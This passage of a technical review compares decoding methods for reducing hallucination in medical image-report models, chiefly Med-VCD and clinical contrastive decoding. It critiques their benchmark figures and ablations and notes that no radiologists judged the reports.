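The average gain over greedy decoding is 8 points. The difference comes mainly from the eye scans in Harvard-FairVLMed, where default decoding did unusually badly. The paper doesn't define the 6%. The closest match is the rise in the original LLaVA-Med's accuracy on MedHEval's chest X-ray questions, from 69.8% to 75.7%.

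Even 8 points would be a large gain, but the comparison may not be fair. The scores for the other decoding methods match those that Xia and colleagues and Chang and colleagues had already published. If Mahdavi and colleagues ran only their own method, differences in prompts or scoring could explain part of the gain.

Med-VCD reduced hallucination in written reports without the usual loss of recall. For LLaVA-Med-1.5, CHAIR fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and recall rose from 13.3% to 20.4%. The component tests are harder to believe. Removing any one part of Med-VCD lowered the same model's RaTEScore from 40.8 to about 31, far below the 39.5 it scored without Med-VCD.

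These tests also don't isolate the effect of the contrast. Removing it raised the original LLaVA-Med's CHAIR from 15.0% to 17.9%, but reducing its strength to 0.1 raised CHAIR only to 15.5%. Most of the benefit therefore remains with very little subtraction, as would be expected if the benefit came from the plausibility constraint.

The paper also does not show that Med-VCD is faster. Its timing table gives 936 seconds for Med-VCD, 904 for VCD and 494 for the unmodified model. The last two figures are identical to those that Huo and colleagues measured with a different model, test and processor, so they are probably copied. If the figures are accurate, Med-VCD is slower than VCD, even though it was meant to avoid VCD's second run.

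### Adding a classifier's opinion

Clinical contrastive decoding (CCD) gives the model information from a second program that has also examined the image. Zhang, Meng and colleagues use a standard classifier that estimates the probability of 14 chest conditions. It then affects the report in two ways:

1. CCD adds the names of all conditions with a probability above 50% to the prompt. It runs the model with and without these names and averages the two sets of log probabilities.
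2. It raises or lowers the score of each condition's name according to the classifier's probability s.

With the default settings, and leaving out ordinary controls such as repetition penalties, the result is

$$z_{\text{CCD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{prompted}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The last term applies only to the names of conditions. A probability of 80% doubles the odds of a name, and CCD caps the logarithm at ±ln 10, which limits any change to a factor of about 3.2. CCD adds evidence, which the other decoding methods can't do. Despite its name, it doesn't subtract a weakened prediction.

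Zhang and colleagues tested CCD with MAIRA-2 on the same MIMIC-CXR cases as the other decoding methods, and also varied its parts:

| Version | RadGraph | CheXbert, 14 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 16.23 | 10.57 |
| Full CCD | 19.01 | 16.02 |
| Random numbers in place of the classifier | 16.51 | 10.29 |
| Names in the prompt, no score changes | 18.78 | 11.47 |
| Score changes, no names in the prompt | 16.71 | 12.06 |
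| Names in the prompt, no averaging | 18.45 | 17.73 |

The random numbers removed nearly all of the gain, so the benefit comes from the classifier's information, not from mixing predictions. Most of the RadGraph gain comes from the names in the prompt. Without averaging in the plain run, 80% of that gain remains and the CheXbert score is higher. Users of a hosted model can't change its token scores, but they could therefore get much of the benefit by running a classifier and including its findings in the prompt.

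CheXbert is a favorable test for CCD because it checks the same kinds of conditions that the classifier predicts. MAIRA-2 also started from a low baseline. For LLaVA-Rad, a stronger model on this test, the 14-condition score rose only from 54.5 to 54.6, although its RaTEScore rose from 54.0 to 55.7. CCD takes about 45% longer than greedy decoding.

The score changes can make the word "effusion" more likely without ensuring that the report affirms the finding, because the word appears in both "there is an effusion" and "there is no effusion". Random errors did little harm on average, but a confident mistake could do more. If the classifier often mistakes one condition for another, CCD puts the wrong name in the prompt and also makes it more likely in the text.

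Other recent methods for reports train new parts, so they aren't pure decoding methods. Srivastava and colleagues generate the report in eight sections, such as lungs and heart, with a small trained add-on for each. For each section, they contrast the full X-ray with a copy in which boxes cover the relevant areas. In their tests, the boxes come from radiologists' markings and eye movements on the same X-rays, and a new patient's X-ray wouldn't have this data. *LEAD* (2026) trains a module that feeds signs of disease into every layer of the language model.

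The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a company's radiology model and its in-house method for limiting hallucination, which was inspired by contrastive decoding.

### Nobody asked the radiologists

The scores for ARCD, CAST, CMID, Med-VCD and CCD come from programs or other AI models, not from clinicians. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 250 answers into categories such as "correct", "overly general" and "hallucination". ARCD increased the share of fully correct answers in every setting. But on chest X-rays, where reports often list several conditions, the fine-tuned model could add plausible but unverified details. The researchers say such answers need expert review.

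Zhang and colleagues also call for radiologists to assess the reports. A radiologist could tell a harmless difference in wording from an error that would change a patient's treatment, which none of the automatic scores can do reliably.
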